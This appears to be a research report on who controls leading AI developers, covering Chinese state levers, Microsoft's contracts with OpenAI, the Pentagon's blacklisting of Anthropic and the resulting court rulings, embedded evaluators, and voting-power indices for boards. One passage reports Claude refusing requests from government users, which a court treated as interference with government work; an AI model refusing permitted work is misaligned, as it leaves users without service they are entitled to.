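In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund linked to China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. That director cannot outvote the other two, but the Financial Times reported in 2023 that the subsidiary's charter gave him or her a say over strategy, mergers and senior appointments, and the right to appoint the person in charge of content.

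ByteDance has said that the holding relates to Chinese media licences and does not affect its business abroad. The charter could give the state influence over Doubao if the subsidiary manages the chatbot's content. But no public report links the director to a decision about Doubao's release or about research at Seed, ByteDance's AI group. A state entity also took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. No state entity is known to hold such a share in Alibaba's cloud business, which builds Qwen, or in Moonshot.

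The national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek is similarly small. It holds 0.39%, up from about 0.28% in July, when 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported the first funding round. The stake is not known to carry special rights, and DeepSeek's articles of association, which would show whether it does, are not public.

### Party organisations

The Communist Party's constitution requires a party organisation in any workplace with at least three full party members. China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for that organisation's activities. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board makes them. In a private company, the party organisation's task is to promote party policy, encourage compliance with the law and represent the staff's interests. Neither document gives it a vote on directors or the right to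 approve a model.

Alibaba and ByteDance both have party committees. Their influence is hard to isolate because members may also be managers. ByteDance's party secretary, for example, has been a vice-president. After regulators closed ByteDance's joke-sharing app Neihan Duanzi in 2018, Zhang apologised, promised to strengthen party work and said the company would expand its content review staff from 6,000 to 10,000. The episode is good evidence of the regulators' power but does not show that the party committee had any of its own. No public record shows a party committee approving or stopping a model at any of the four developers.

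### Registering a model

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, give the state its most direct power over a release. They apply to services for the public in China that could influence public opinion. Before launch, the developer must:

1. Test the model. Under a 2024 technical standard, it needs at least 2,000 test questions on prohibited content, such as calls to overthrow the political system. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
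2. Test its refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a separate set that it should.
3. Submit the results and details of its training data to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration, which may test the model itself.
4. Wait for the national office to accept the registration.

The regulator has used this power on nearly every major developer. ByteDance, Zhipu, MiniMax and others opened their chatbots to the public at the end of August 2023, after receiving approval. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing how models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others answered questions on politically sensitive subjects.

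The rules do not cover a model that a company trains and uses only internally. They therefore let officials stop a chatbot's launch, but not choose a training method or stop a dangerous experiment inside a laboratory. The main public evidence concerns political content, and there is no known case of the regulator blocking a leading model because it might, for example, help someone build a weapon.

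### Intelligence and data law

Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they learn about it. The Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation. It also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official permission.

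An intelligence agency could use these provisions to demand users' conversations with a chatbot. It is less clear whether it could also demand a model's weights or a secret change to the model's behaviour, since neither law mentions them. No such demand to the four developers has become public, but this is weak evidence that none has been made, because a company that received one would have to keep it secret.

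The Cyberspace Administration's use of its powers over data is easier to observe. In September 2026 it was examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Anthropic's model Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which relays a report by Gizmodo. The outcome is unconfirmed. Such an inquiry lets officials examine how a company handles data even if the state owns none of its shares.

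### Permission to travel

Exit rules in force since September 15, 2026 allow China to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules and their conduct may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes the restrictions as sweeping.

Officials have reportedly gone further. Bloomberg's sources said that some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had needed permission to travel abroad since early 2026, before the new rules took effect. By September, officials had told some founders and executives that their spouses and children needed it too, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, relays the report and notes that the restrictions are not a blanket ban. It is unclear whether the families of all affected employees face the same requirement.

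The exit rules cover people who have broken export rules, but the reported restrictions apply to people because of their jobs, so the legal basis for requiring permission from someone who has done nothing wrong is uncertain. The reports rely on anonymous sources, and the Chinese government has not published a list of those affected.

Some pressure may come through employers. In March 2025, The Information reported that High-Flyer was holding the passports of some DeepSeek staff. That would give Liang, as well as the state, leverage over them.

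Travel restrictions make it harder for a company's staff to resist their founder or the state. OpenAI's employees forced its board to back down in 2023 because they could all move to Microsoft. A DeepSeek researcher who cannot leave China can join Alibaba or ByteDance, but not an American laboratory.

### How China undid the Manus sale

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user. Its engineers began building the agent in Beijing, and the company later moved to Singapore.

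| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | The founders set up a company in Beijing, where engineers develop an early version |
| Mid-2025 | The headquarters and core team move to Singapore |
| December 29, 2025 | Manus announces that it is joining Meta, for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion |
| January 8, 2026 | China's Ministry of Commerce announces that it will assess the deal |
| April 27, 2026 | A security review office prohibits the acquisition and orders the parties to undo it |
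| August 11, 2026 | Manus tells users that it is separating from Meta |

China's foreign investment rules cover direct and indirect purchases in sensitive fields, including key technologies. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that a foreign buyer can have "control" with less than half the shares if it can materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The review has three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last. They can approve the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it, and companies cannot appeal.

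China's jurisdiction over the deal was not obvious, because Meta, an American company, had bought Manus, a Singaporean one. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports that the order refers to the "Manus acquisition project". Chambers' *Offshore shell onshore roots jurisdiction in the Meta Manus transaction* argues that this wording let officials treat the early work in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale as one continuous matter. The published decision gives no reasons, so this argument is an inference. The Ministry of Commerce had also mentioned export controls and data transfers as possible grounds, but officials have not publicly found that Manus broke the rules on either.

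The Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) calls the decision unexpected. Chambers thinks it probably followed failed private talks, because the rules give companies chances to explain or change a deal before it is prohibited. The state also had power over the people involved. In March, before the decision, the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China.

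China's prohibition of Meta's acquisition of Manus is the clearest contested decision between the Chinese state and an AI company. The founders and Meta wanted the sale and had announced it, but the state overruled them. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) describes this as a rare unwinding of a major cross-border technology deal. The case establishes that the state can decide who may own such a company, even one that has moved abroad, but it does not show who decides what the company builds. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, argued that AI companies could still expand overseas.

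### Who decides on open weights

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their leading models. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but has kept some of its largest, such as Qwen3-Max, closed. ByteDance has published smaller models but kept its main Doubao models closed. All four answer to the same government, so these differences are good evidence that the companies made their own choices. Liang defended DeepSeek's policy in a 2024 interview, saying that publishing research helped attract talented people and that the company would not become closed.

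The state has also favoured open models, so it and the companies have not yet disagreed about publishing them. A case in which a company wanted to publish a model and the state objected would be a better test of who controls the decision.

New export rules make such a dispute more likely. On October 16, 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), companies must already register some transfers in advance. The draft treats different ways of reaching foreign users differently:

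- A foreigner who uses a Chinese model through a website, an app or a paid connection is outside the controls.
- A company that licenses a model to a foreign customer, or installs it on servers abroad, may need permission.
- A company that publishes a model openly gets a licence automatically.

*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes these distinctions. By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). This report came from the same state-affiliated account, which had reason to reassure foreign customers. According to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026), the account also said that companies could continue their commercial work "as usual".

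The process took less than a week, so it does not seem to have been a serious obstacle. But a company now has to deal with a ministry before some transfers, where previously it had to consult nobody. Officials could later make the automatic licence discretionary. Public comment on the draft closed on November 15, and the final list may differ.

### Who chooses the chips

The state has intervened more openly in which chips the companies buy. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for China. Some companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. In January 2026 Reuters reported that officials had conditionally allowed ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek to buy a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200. Both reports rely on anonymous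 sources, but both describe officials deciding whether companies may buy the foreign chips they want. American export rules also limit what the companies can buy.

The state has had less success getting developers to train on Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips for its next model. Repeated technical failures led DeepSeek to return to Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's only for running the model. The attempt helped delay the release. Officials influenced DeepSeek's plans and timetable, but its engineers' technical findings determined which chips it used for training.

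This fits Aghion and Tirole's account of authority. An official can easily check whether a company has ordered a forbidden chip but will find it much harder to judge whether a training run failed because the chips were unsuitable, so DeepSeek's engineers have more real authority over that question.

### Who replaces the leaders

Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, announced his resignation in March 2026. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, accepted it in a letter to staff. He kept Zhou Jingren in charge of the laboratory and joined a new group to coordinate work on the company's main models. Alibaba's management therefore handled the change, and there is no public sign that officials took part.

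Zhang's reasons for resigning at ByteDance are less clear. He said in 2021 that he lacked some of the skills of an ideal manager and wanted to concentrate on long-term questions. Chinese regulators were taking action against many internet companies at the time, so he may also have wanted to attract less attention. No evidence establishes that officials asked him to leave.

The strongest precedent for state pressure on a founder is Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba. Regulators stopped Ant's stock market listing in November 2020, days after Jack Ma had criticised them in a speech, and then made the company restructure. In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma's share of the votes would fall from more than half to about 6%. Although the case concerned finance, it shows that a Chinese founder can lose majority voting control after a conflict with the state.

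Officials are not known to have ordered the removal of the leader of any of the four developers, so the state's power over their leadership should be recorded as "untested".

### Founders within limits, or a state with a veto

Some evidence suggests that founders run these companies within broad limits. Liang raised more than 150 billion yuan and gave almost none of the investors a vote. Companies under the same government have made different decisions about open weights. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after officials had encouraged it to use Huawei. According to one of Jiang's sources, Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek was interested only in improving the intelligence of its models. If the state directed the company's research, it would have had little reason to let him promise that without having a vote itself.

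The other reading is that the state has a veto but rarely needs to use it, because founders avoid plans that officials would reject. The Manus case shows that the state can block foreign sales, and Ma's experience gives every founder a reason to be careful. The registration rules also make companies train their chatbots to avoid certain political answers before any official objects. In that case, the change in the companies' behaviour is visible from the rule itself.

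The two readings fit different decisions. Founders and managers appear to decide what to research, whom to hire and, so far, whether to publish weights. The state has prevailed on foreign ownership, chip imports and what chatbots tell the Chinese public about politics. No public evidence shows that a founder changed a particular research, hiring or release plan to suit officials, which weakens the claim that the state holds a hidden veto over those decisions. The claim that founders control them is also hard to confirm, because Chinese leaders and founders both want capable domestic models, so the state has had little reason to oppose the founders.

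DeepSeek may soon have to disclose more about who controls it. It has reportedly hired the investment bank CITIC Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai, with an application planned for the end of 2026. The prospectus would have to name the person who actually controls the company and describe any special shareholder rights. It should therefore show who manages Ningbo Cheng'en and whether the national AI fund has more power than its 0.39% stake alone would give it, though probably not what officials have privately asked Liang to do.

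## Partners and governments without votes

The Chinese state can stop a chatbot's launch or a foreign sale without owning shares. American developers also depend on outsiders who choose none of their directors, including the federal government and the firms that supply their computing power.

### What Microsoft can demand from OpenAI

Microsoft helped to reverse Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 with its offer of jobs, but its lasting rights over OpenAI come from contracts. The two companies rewrote those contracts in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured, and again in April 2026. The table compares the terms that Microsoft (2025) and Microsoft (2026) announced.

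| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion | Microsoft remains a major shareholder |
| Licence to models and products | Runs through 2032, exclusive until OpenAI reaches AGI | Runs through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Confidential research methods | Access until an expert panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
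| Sales to developers | Only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, until AGI | Through any cloud, though products normally appear on Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Computing power | OpenAI buys another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft loses its right of first refusal | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |

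OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 may have reduced Microsoft's stake to about 23%.

Under the original partnership, OpenAI's board alone decided when the company had built AGI, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, so the board could have cut off its largest partner by declaring that OpenAI had built it. The October agreement gave Microsoft no vote on the question, but it required an independent panel to verify any declaration and extended Microsoft's licence to models built after AGI.

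In April, Microsoft and OpenAI made OpenAI's payments independent of its technological progress. Directions on Microsoft (2026), from a firm that analyses Microsoft's business, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both conclude that the AGI condition is gone. That is clearly true of the payments. However, the April announcement does not mention Microsoft's access to research methods, and it is unconfirmed whether the panel still affects that access.

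Microsoft has had at least one formal power over OpenAI's model releases. According to the October announcement, OpenAI "is now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria". This implies that the earlier contract restricted such releases and that the new one still sets conditions. OpenAI had already published two open-weight models in August 2025, presumably with Microsoft's agreement, and Microsoft is not publicly known to have refused such a release.

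A licence can also let a partner release a model that its developer is still reviewing. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India, using an early GPT-4, before its joint safety board with OpenAI had approved it. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. OpenAI's safety committee can now halt OpenAI's own releases, but the published terms leave unclear whether a halt would bind Microsoft if it already had the model.

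The best test of Microsoft's contractual power concerned where OpenAI could sell its products. In early 2026, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. According to Directions on Microsoft, Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. The April amendment then allowed OpenAI to sell everything through any cloud. In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. But Microsoft gave up an exclusive right that OpenAI wanted to escape, which suggests that its leverage had declined since 2023.

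### Amazon and Google as Anthropic's suppliers

Amazon and Google hold shares in Anthropic that carry no general vote, so their leverage comes mainly from supplying it with chips. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million TPUs, Google's AI chips. In April 2026 it committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud, for up to five gigawatts of capacity.

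The two suppliers have different interests. Amazon earns money when its cloud customers use Claude, but since 2026 it has also had a reason to want OpenAI to succeed. Google sells Claude through its cloud while its laboratory builds Gemini, a direct competitor. Withholding chips could slow a rival, but Google would also lose a very large customer and reduce the value of its shares in Anthropic.

Anthropic limits the risk by training on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. A sole supplier could stop Tern's training run altogether. If Tern instead rented half its chips from each of two suppliers and one cut it off, a three-month run would take at least six months, and longer if engineers had to rewrite the software. That would hurt Tern badly, but Holm could still choose what to train.

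Neither Amazon nor Google is publicly known to have changed an Anthropic decision about a model. The UK's competition regulator concluded in November 2024 that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic, but most of the present supply contracts were signed later. Federal Trade Commission staff reported in January 2025 that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers can include rights to be consulted and limits on the developer's other deals. Private terms of this kind might affect a release without outsiders knowing.

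### The Pentagon's demand

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was a satisfied customer of Anthropic until 2026. Its contractors had built Claude into military software, and it had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, the terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack targets by itself.

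The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

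Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic still refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining goods and services for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

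Amodei publicly refused the terms on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept them. He had also conducted the negotiations by email and attended the meeting. The court's account mentions no vote by Anthropic's board and no role for its trust. The available evidence therefore suggests that Amodei had de facto control over the refusal, although the board may have approved it in private.

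At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which both have military contracts, and could have cut Anthropic off from most of its computing power. In early March, Amazon, Google and Microsoft each said they would keep offering Claude to customers for non-Pentagon work.

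### What the refusal cost

Agencies including the Treasury and the State Department ended their use of Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic told the court that if the measures stayed in force, it could lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. A preliminary injunction suspended many of the measures on March 26. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic later said the designation had already cost it billions in lost business. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen during the case, and the dispute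 did not prevent the company from listing in November. Anthropic could afford to refuse, but a smaller company that relied on military contracts might not have survived the same measures.

### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything before her. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order military contractors to boycott the company.

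Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers. Her objection was that its conduct did not fit a real fear of sabotage:

- Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security a few days before he declared it a danger.
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the risk assessment, emailed Amodei on March 4, the day after the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.
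- The government later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work.
- Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding the other designation by two votes to one. The statute before Lin concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The 2018 law before the appeals court covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use, and the majority held that such manipulation requires no bad motive.

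The judges also disagreed about what Anthropic can do to a customer. Lin emphasised that an installed model is static and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The D.C. Circuit majority considered it enough that Anthropic trains restrictions into each version, because the military will eventually need to upgrade. Both courts considered an episode in which Claude refused requests from government users. Lin noted that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit treated such refusals as evidence that the restrictions could interfere with government work.

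Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), she read "manipulate" as requiring deceptive and subversive acts, whereas Anthropic had openly enforced the terms of a contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

| Government action | What it would do | Position after the two rulings |
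|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to federal agencies | End all federal use of Anthropic's products | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's order to military contractors | End all their business with Anthropic, even unrelated business | Struck down |
| Designation under the older procurement law | Exclude Anthropic from national security systems | Struck down |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Exclude Claude from the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work on them | Upheld |

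The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but it cannot make its contractors abandon Anthropic altogether. Neither result is final. The government had appealed Lin's earlier injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch.

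### How the other developers answered

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Those suppliers' agreements suggest he was right about the outcome, although some of them had similar concerns.

OpenAI announced an agreement for the Pentagon's classified network within hours of Trump's order. Altman said the Pentagon had agreed to principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility over the use of force. But the contract allowed all lawful purposes and relied largely on existing law and technical safeguards to enforce those principles. After criticism, Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had rushed the deal, and the parties added clearer language on surveillance. In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but his objection concerned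 the main difference between the two companies' positions. OpenAI accepted the government's view of what is lawful as the outer limit, while Anthropic wanted two prohibitions that would hold even if the law changed.

Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. According to The Information, Google followed in April with an agreement that gave it no right to veto lawful military decisions. Hundreds of Google employees had unsuccessfully asked Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work.

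OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. This indicates that some staff disagreed with their employers' position, but the brief did not change either company's contract. It is unclear how much pressure influenced the agreements, since only OpenAI's leaders publicly described terms they had sought.

### What the White House Accord requires

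On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leading American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence." The accord's commitments are voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report of December 3, gives the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

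These deadlines concern how each company checks its own work. They do not give the government or an auditor the right to approve a model, so a company could receive a critical audit and release the model anyway. The auditors' influence will depend on whom they report to and whether they can publish. An auditor who reports only to the chief executive adds little when the safety team already reports to the same person, but one who reports to independent directors could make the board less dependent on management.

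Breaking a voluntary promise can still have consequences, because the government is a large customer and could take the breach into account when it awards contracts. After the Anthropic dispute, companies also have reason to think that refusing the administration may hurt their business. It is too early to tell whether the accord has changed any decisions, because the first deadline has not passed.

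### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun to let outsiders examine their work from within. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

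| | METR at Anthropic | The four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they may see | Much of what an employee can see | Material within a scope agreed for each organisation |
| What they may publish | Their own reports, which Anthropic cannot veto | Their own findings |
| What the company may do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |
| What they may decide | Nothing about training or release | Nothing about training or release |

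METR is only partly comparable to a bank examiner. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct, but no regulator backs METR, and Anthropic can presumably end the arrangement.

Even narrow redactions can remove important evidence. On November 5, METR published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help others accelerate. Readers therefore cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

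METR also criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. On November 10, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The timing makes it plausible that METR's work contributed, but the public evidence does not show that it changed Anthropic's mind. Anthropic said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

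### Blocking and directing

A partner or government that can block a company's decisions can rule out an option, but whoever runs the company chooses among the rest. Picking the option requires the power to direct the company. The Pentagon could exclude Claude from its systems, but it could not obtain a version of Claude without Anthropic's two prohibitions. Microsoft could limit where OpenAI sold its models, but that did not let it decide how OpenAI trained them.

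Directing a developer also takes more knowledge, as the Chinese state showed when it tried to move DeepSeek's training to Huawei chips. METR's staff may know enough to recommend a change at Anthropic, but they cannot order one.

A block can work like an order if its cost is high enough. Suppose Tern has a $200 million military contract, and Holm would give up as much as $500 million to keep a restriction on the use of Tern's model. If the government can cancel only that contract, Holm will refuse to remove the restriction. If it can also drive away other customers worth $3 billion, Holm will comply, and the government will have set the terms on which Tern supplies the model.

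The Defense Production Act might have let the Pentagon get the same result directly. Hegseth never invoked it against Anthropic, and it is unclear whether a court would let him use it to make a developer retrain a model or remove restrictions from a contract. That power should be recorded as "untested". The broader sanctions were tested, and Anthropic refused despite the threat of losing billions. Its leaders may have valued the two prohibitions more than the money, or they may have expected a court to reduce the losses.

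## Which structures concentrate command most

The number of people who must agree on a decision varies widely among the leading developers. One person can choose Meta's whole board, while choosing OpenAI's takes six people. Two measures help compare these differences.

The smallest deciding group is the fewest people who can settle a decision by agreeing. For the election of Alphabet's directors, that group is Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold 52.7% of the votes.

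The Banzhaf index, proposed by the American lawyer John Banzhaf in 1965, measures how much each voter matters. A voter is decisive in a combination of yes and no votes if changing that one vote would change the result. A voter's index is the number of times they are decisive across all possible combinations, divided by the sum of those counts for all voters.

### Working out the index

At Alphabet, Page has 27.4% of the votes, Brin 25.3% and everyone else 47.3%. If the other shareholders vote as a bloc, any two of the three voters can outvote the third. Page is therefore decisive only when Brin and the bloc disagree, which they do in two of the four ways they can vote. The same is true for Brin and the bloc, so all three have an index of one third, although the bloc has almost twice as many votes as Brin.

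If the other shareholders instead split evenly, Page wins whenever the founders disagree, with 27.4% plus half of 47.3%, or 51.05%. His index is therefore 100% and Brin's is zero, even though their holdings differ by only 2.1 percentage points.

Treating the two founders as a bloc is probably more accurate, since most of the other shareholders' votes apparently went to the June 2026 proposal for one vote per share, and either founder could have given it a majority by joining them.

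Anthropic needs two calculations because different people elect different directors. On ordinary shareholder votes, any four of the seven founders can direct the 50.1% held by their company. A founder is decisive when the other six split evenly, which happens in 20 of their 64 possible voting combinations. This applies equally to all seven, so each has an index of one seventh, or 14.3%.

If one founder left, public shareholders would in effect take that founder's place. The six remaining founders would split evenly in 20 of the 64 possible combinations of votes, and in those cases the founders' votes would follow those of the Class A shareholders. Treated as a bloc, the Class A shareholders would be decisive exactly as often as each remaining founder. Outside investors would have somewhat less influence than the whole bloc, because the founders own Class A shares too.

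The trust elects the other four directors. If the trustees choose directors by majority vote, as they choose new trustees, three of the current four must agree. A trustee is decisive when exactly two of the other three vote yes, which happens in 3 of the 8 possible combinations of their votes. Each trustee has an index of 25%. Filling the fifth seat would reduce each trustee's index to 20%. Electing a director would still take three votes, but ties would be impossible if all five voted.

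At OpenAI, any six of the foundation's eleven directors can choose the company's whole board. A director's vote is decisive when the other ten split evenly, which happens in 252 of the 1,024 possible combinations of their votes.

| Voters | What they decide | Smallest deciding group | Index of each voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | SpaceX's board | 1 | 100% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta's board | 1 | 100% |
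| Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek's shareholder votes | 1, almost certainly | 100% |
| Page, Brin and a bloc of other shareholders | Alphabet's board | 2 | 33.3% |
| Anthropic's four trustees | Four of its seven directors | 3 | 25% |
| Anthropic's seven founders | The other three directors and shareholder proposals | 4 | 14.3% |
| The OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors | OpenAI's whole board | 6 | 9.1% |

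Where everyone has one vote, the index is one divided by the number of voters. It is more useful when somebody has an advantage, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did on its board in 2026. While one of the trust's seats was vacant, his power to break ties was equivalent to a second vote. He was decisive in 20 of the 32 ways the other five directors could vote, while each of them was decisive in 8 of 32. His index was therefore 33.3%, and each of theirs was 13.3%. On a full board, every director has 14.3%, so the trust more than doubled his share of the board's voting power by leaving the seat empty.

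The index assumes that each voter is equally likely to vote yes or no, regardless of how the others vote. Real directors read the same papers and may be friends, so the figures describe the voting rules rather than predict any particular vote.

### Who can settle each decision

The smallest group that can decide also depends on the decision. The table gives the smallest number of people inside each company who could replace its chief executive, stop a release the chief executive wants, or change the rules about who is in control.

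| Developer | Replace the chief executive | Stop a release the chief executive wants | Change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (SpaceX) | Musk | Nobody for long, since Musk can replace most directors | Musk |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody for long, since Zuckerberg can replace the directors | Zuckerberg, unless a court intervenes |
| DeepSeek | Liang | Nobody is known to have this power | Liang |
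| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Page and Brin, or 6 of 10 directors | The same people | Page and Brin, by replacing directors who object |
| Anthropic | 4 of 7 directors, or 3 trustees if they first replace directors | 4 of 7 directors | At least 6 people for an ordinary charter amendment |
| OpenAI | 5 of 9 directors, or 6 of the foundation's 11 if the board refuses | A majority of the safety committee, or 5 of 9 directors | 6 of the foundation's 11 directors can give up its special stock |

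The figure of six for amending Anthropic's charter combines a majority of four directors with a majority of four founders, counting Dario and Daniela Amodei once because they belong to both groups. The trust must have elected at least one of the four directors. More people would have to agree if the amendment also needed another share class's consent. On Mowshowitz's reading, overriding the trust also takes employees' votes, though how many is unconfirmed. Three trustees may also need someone else's approval to fill one of their four seats.

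OpenAI's company and foundation boards can share members, and six directors who sit on both can outvote the other directors on each. At Anthropic, by contrast, no trustee is a founder or a director.

Alibaba does not fit the table easily, because its partnership nominates most of the directors but the shareholders elect them.

All these counts are based on full attendance. If only five of OpenAI's nine directors came to a meeting, three could pass a resolution under Delaware's default rules.

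A high number in the first column can also concentrate command further. If the chief executive makes most decisions alone, each additional person needed to dismiss the chief executive makes him or her harder to remove.

### How the order changes in practice

On paper, replacing the chief executive takes one person at SpaceX, Meta and DeepSeek, two at Alphabet, three at Anthropic, and five at OpenAI, or six if the company's board refuses.

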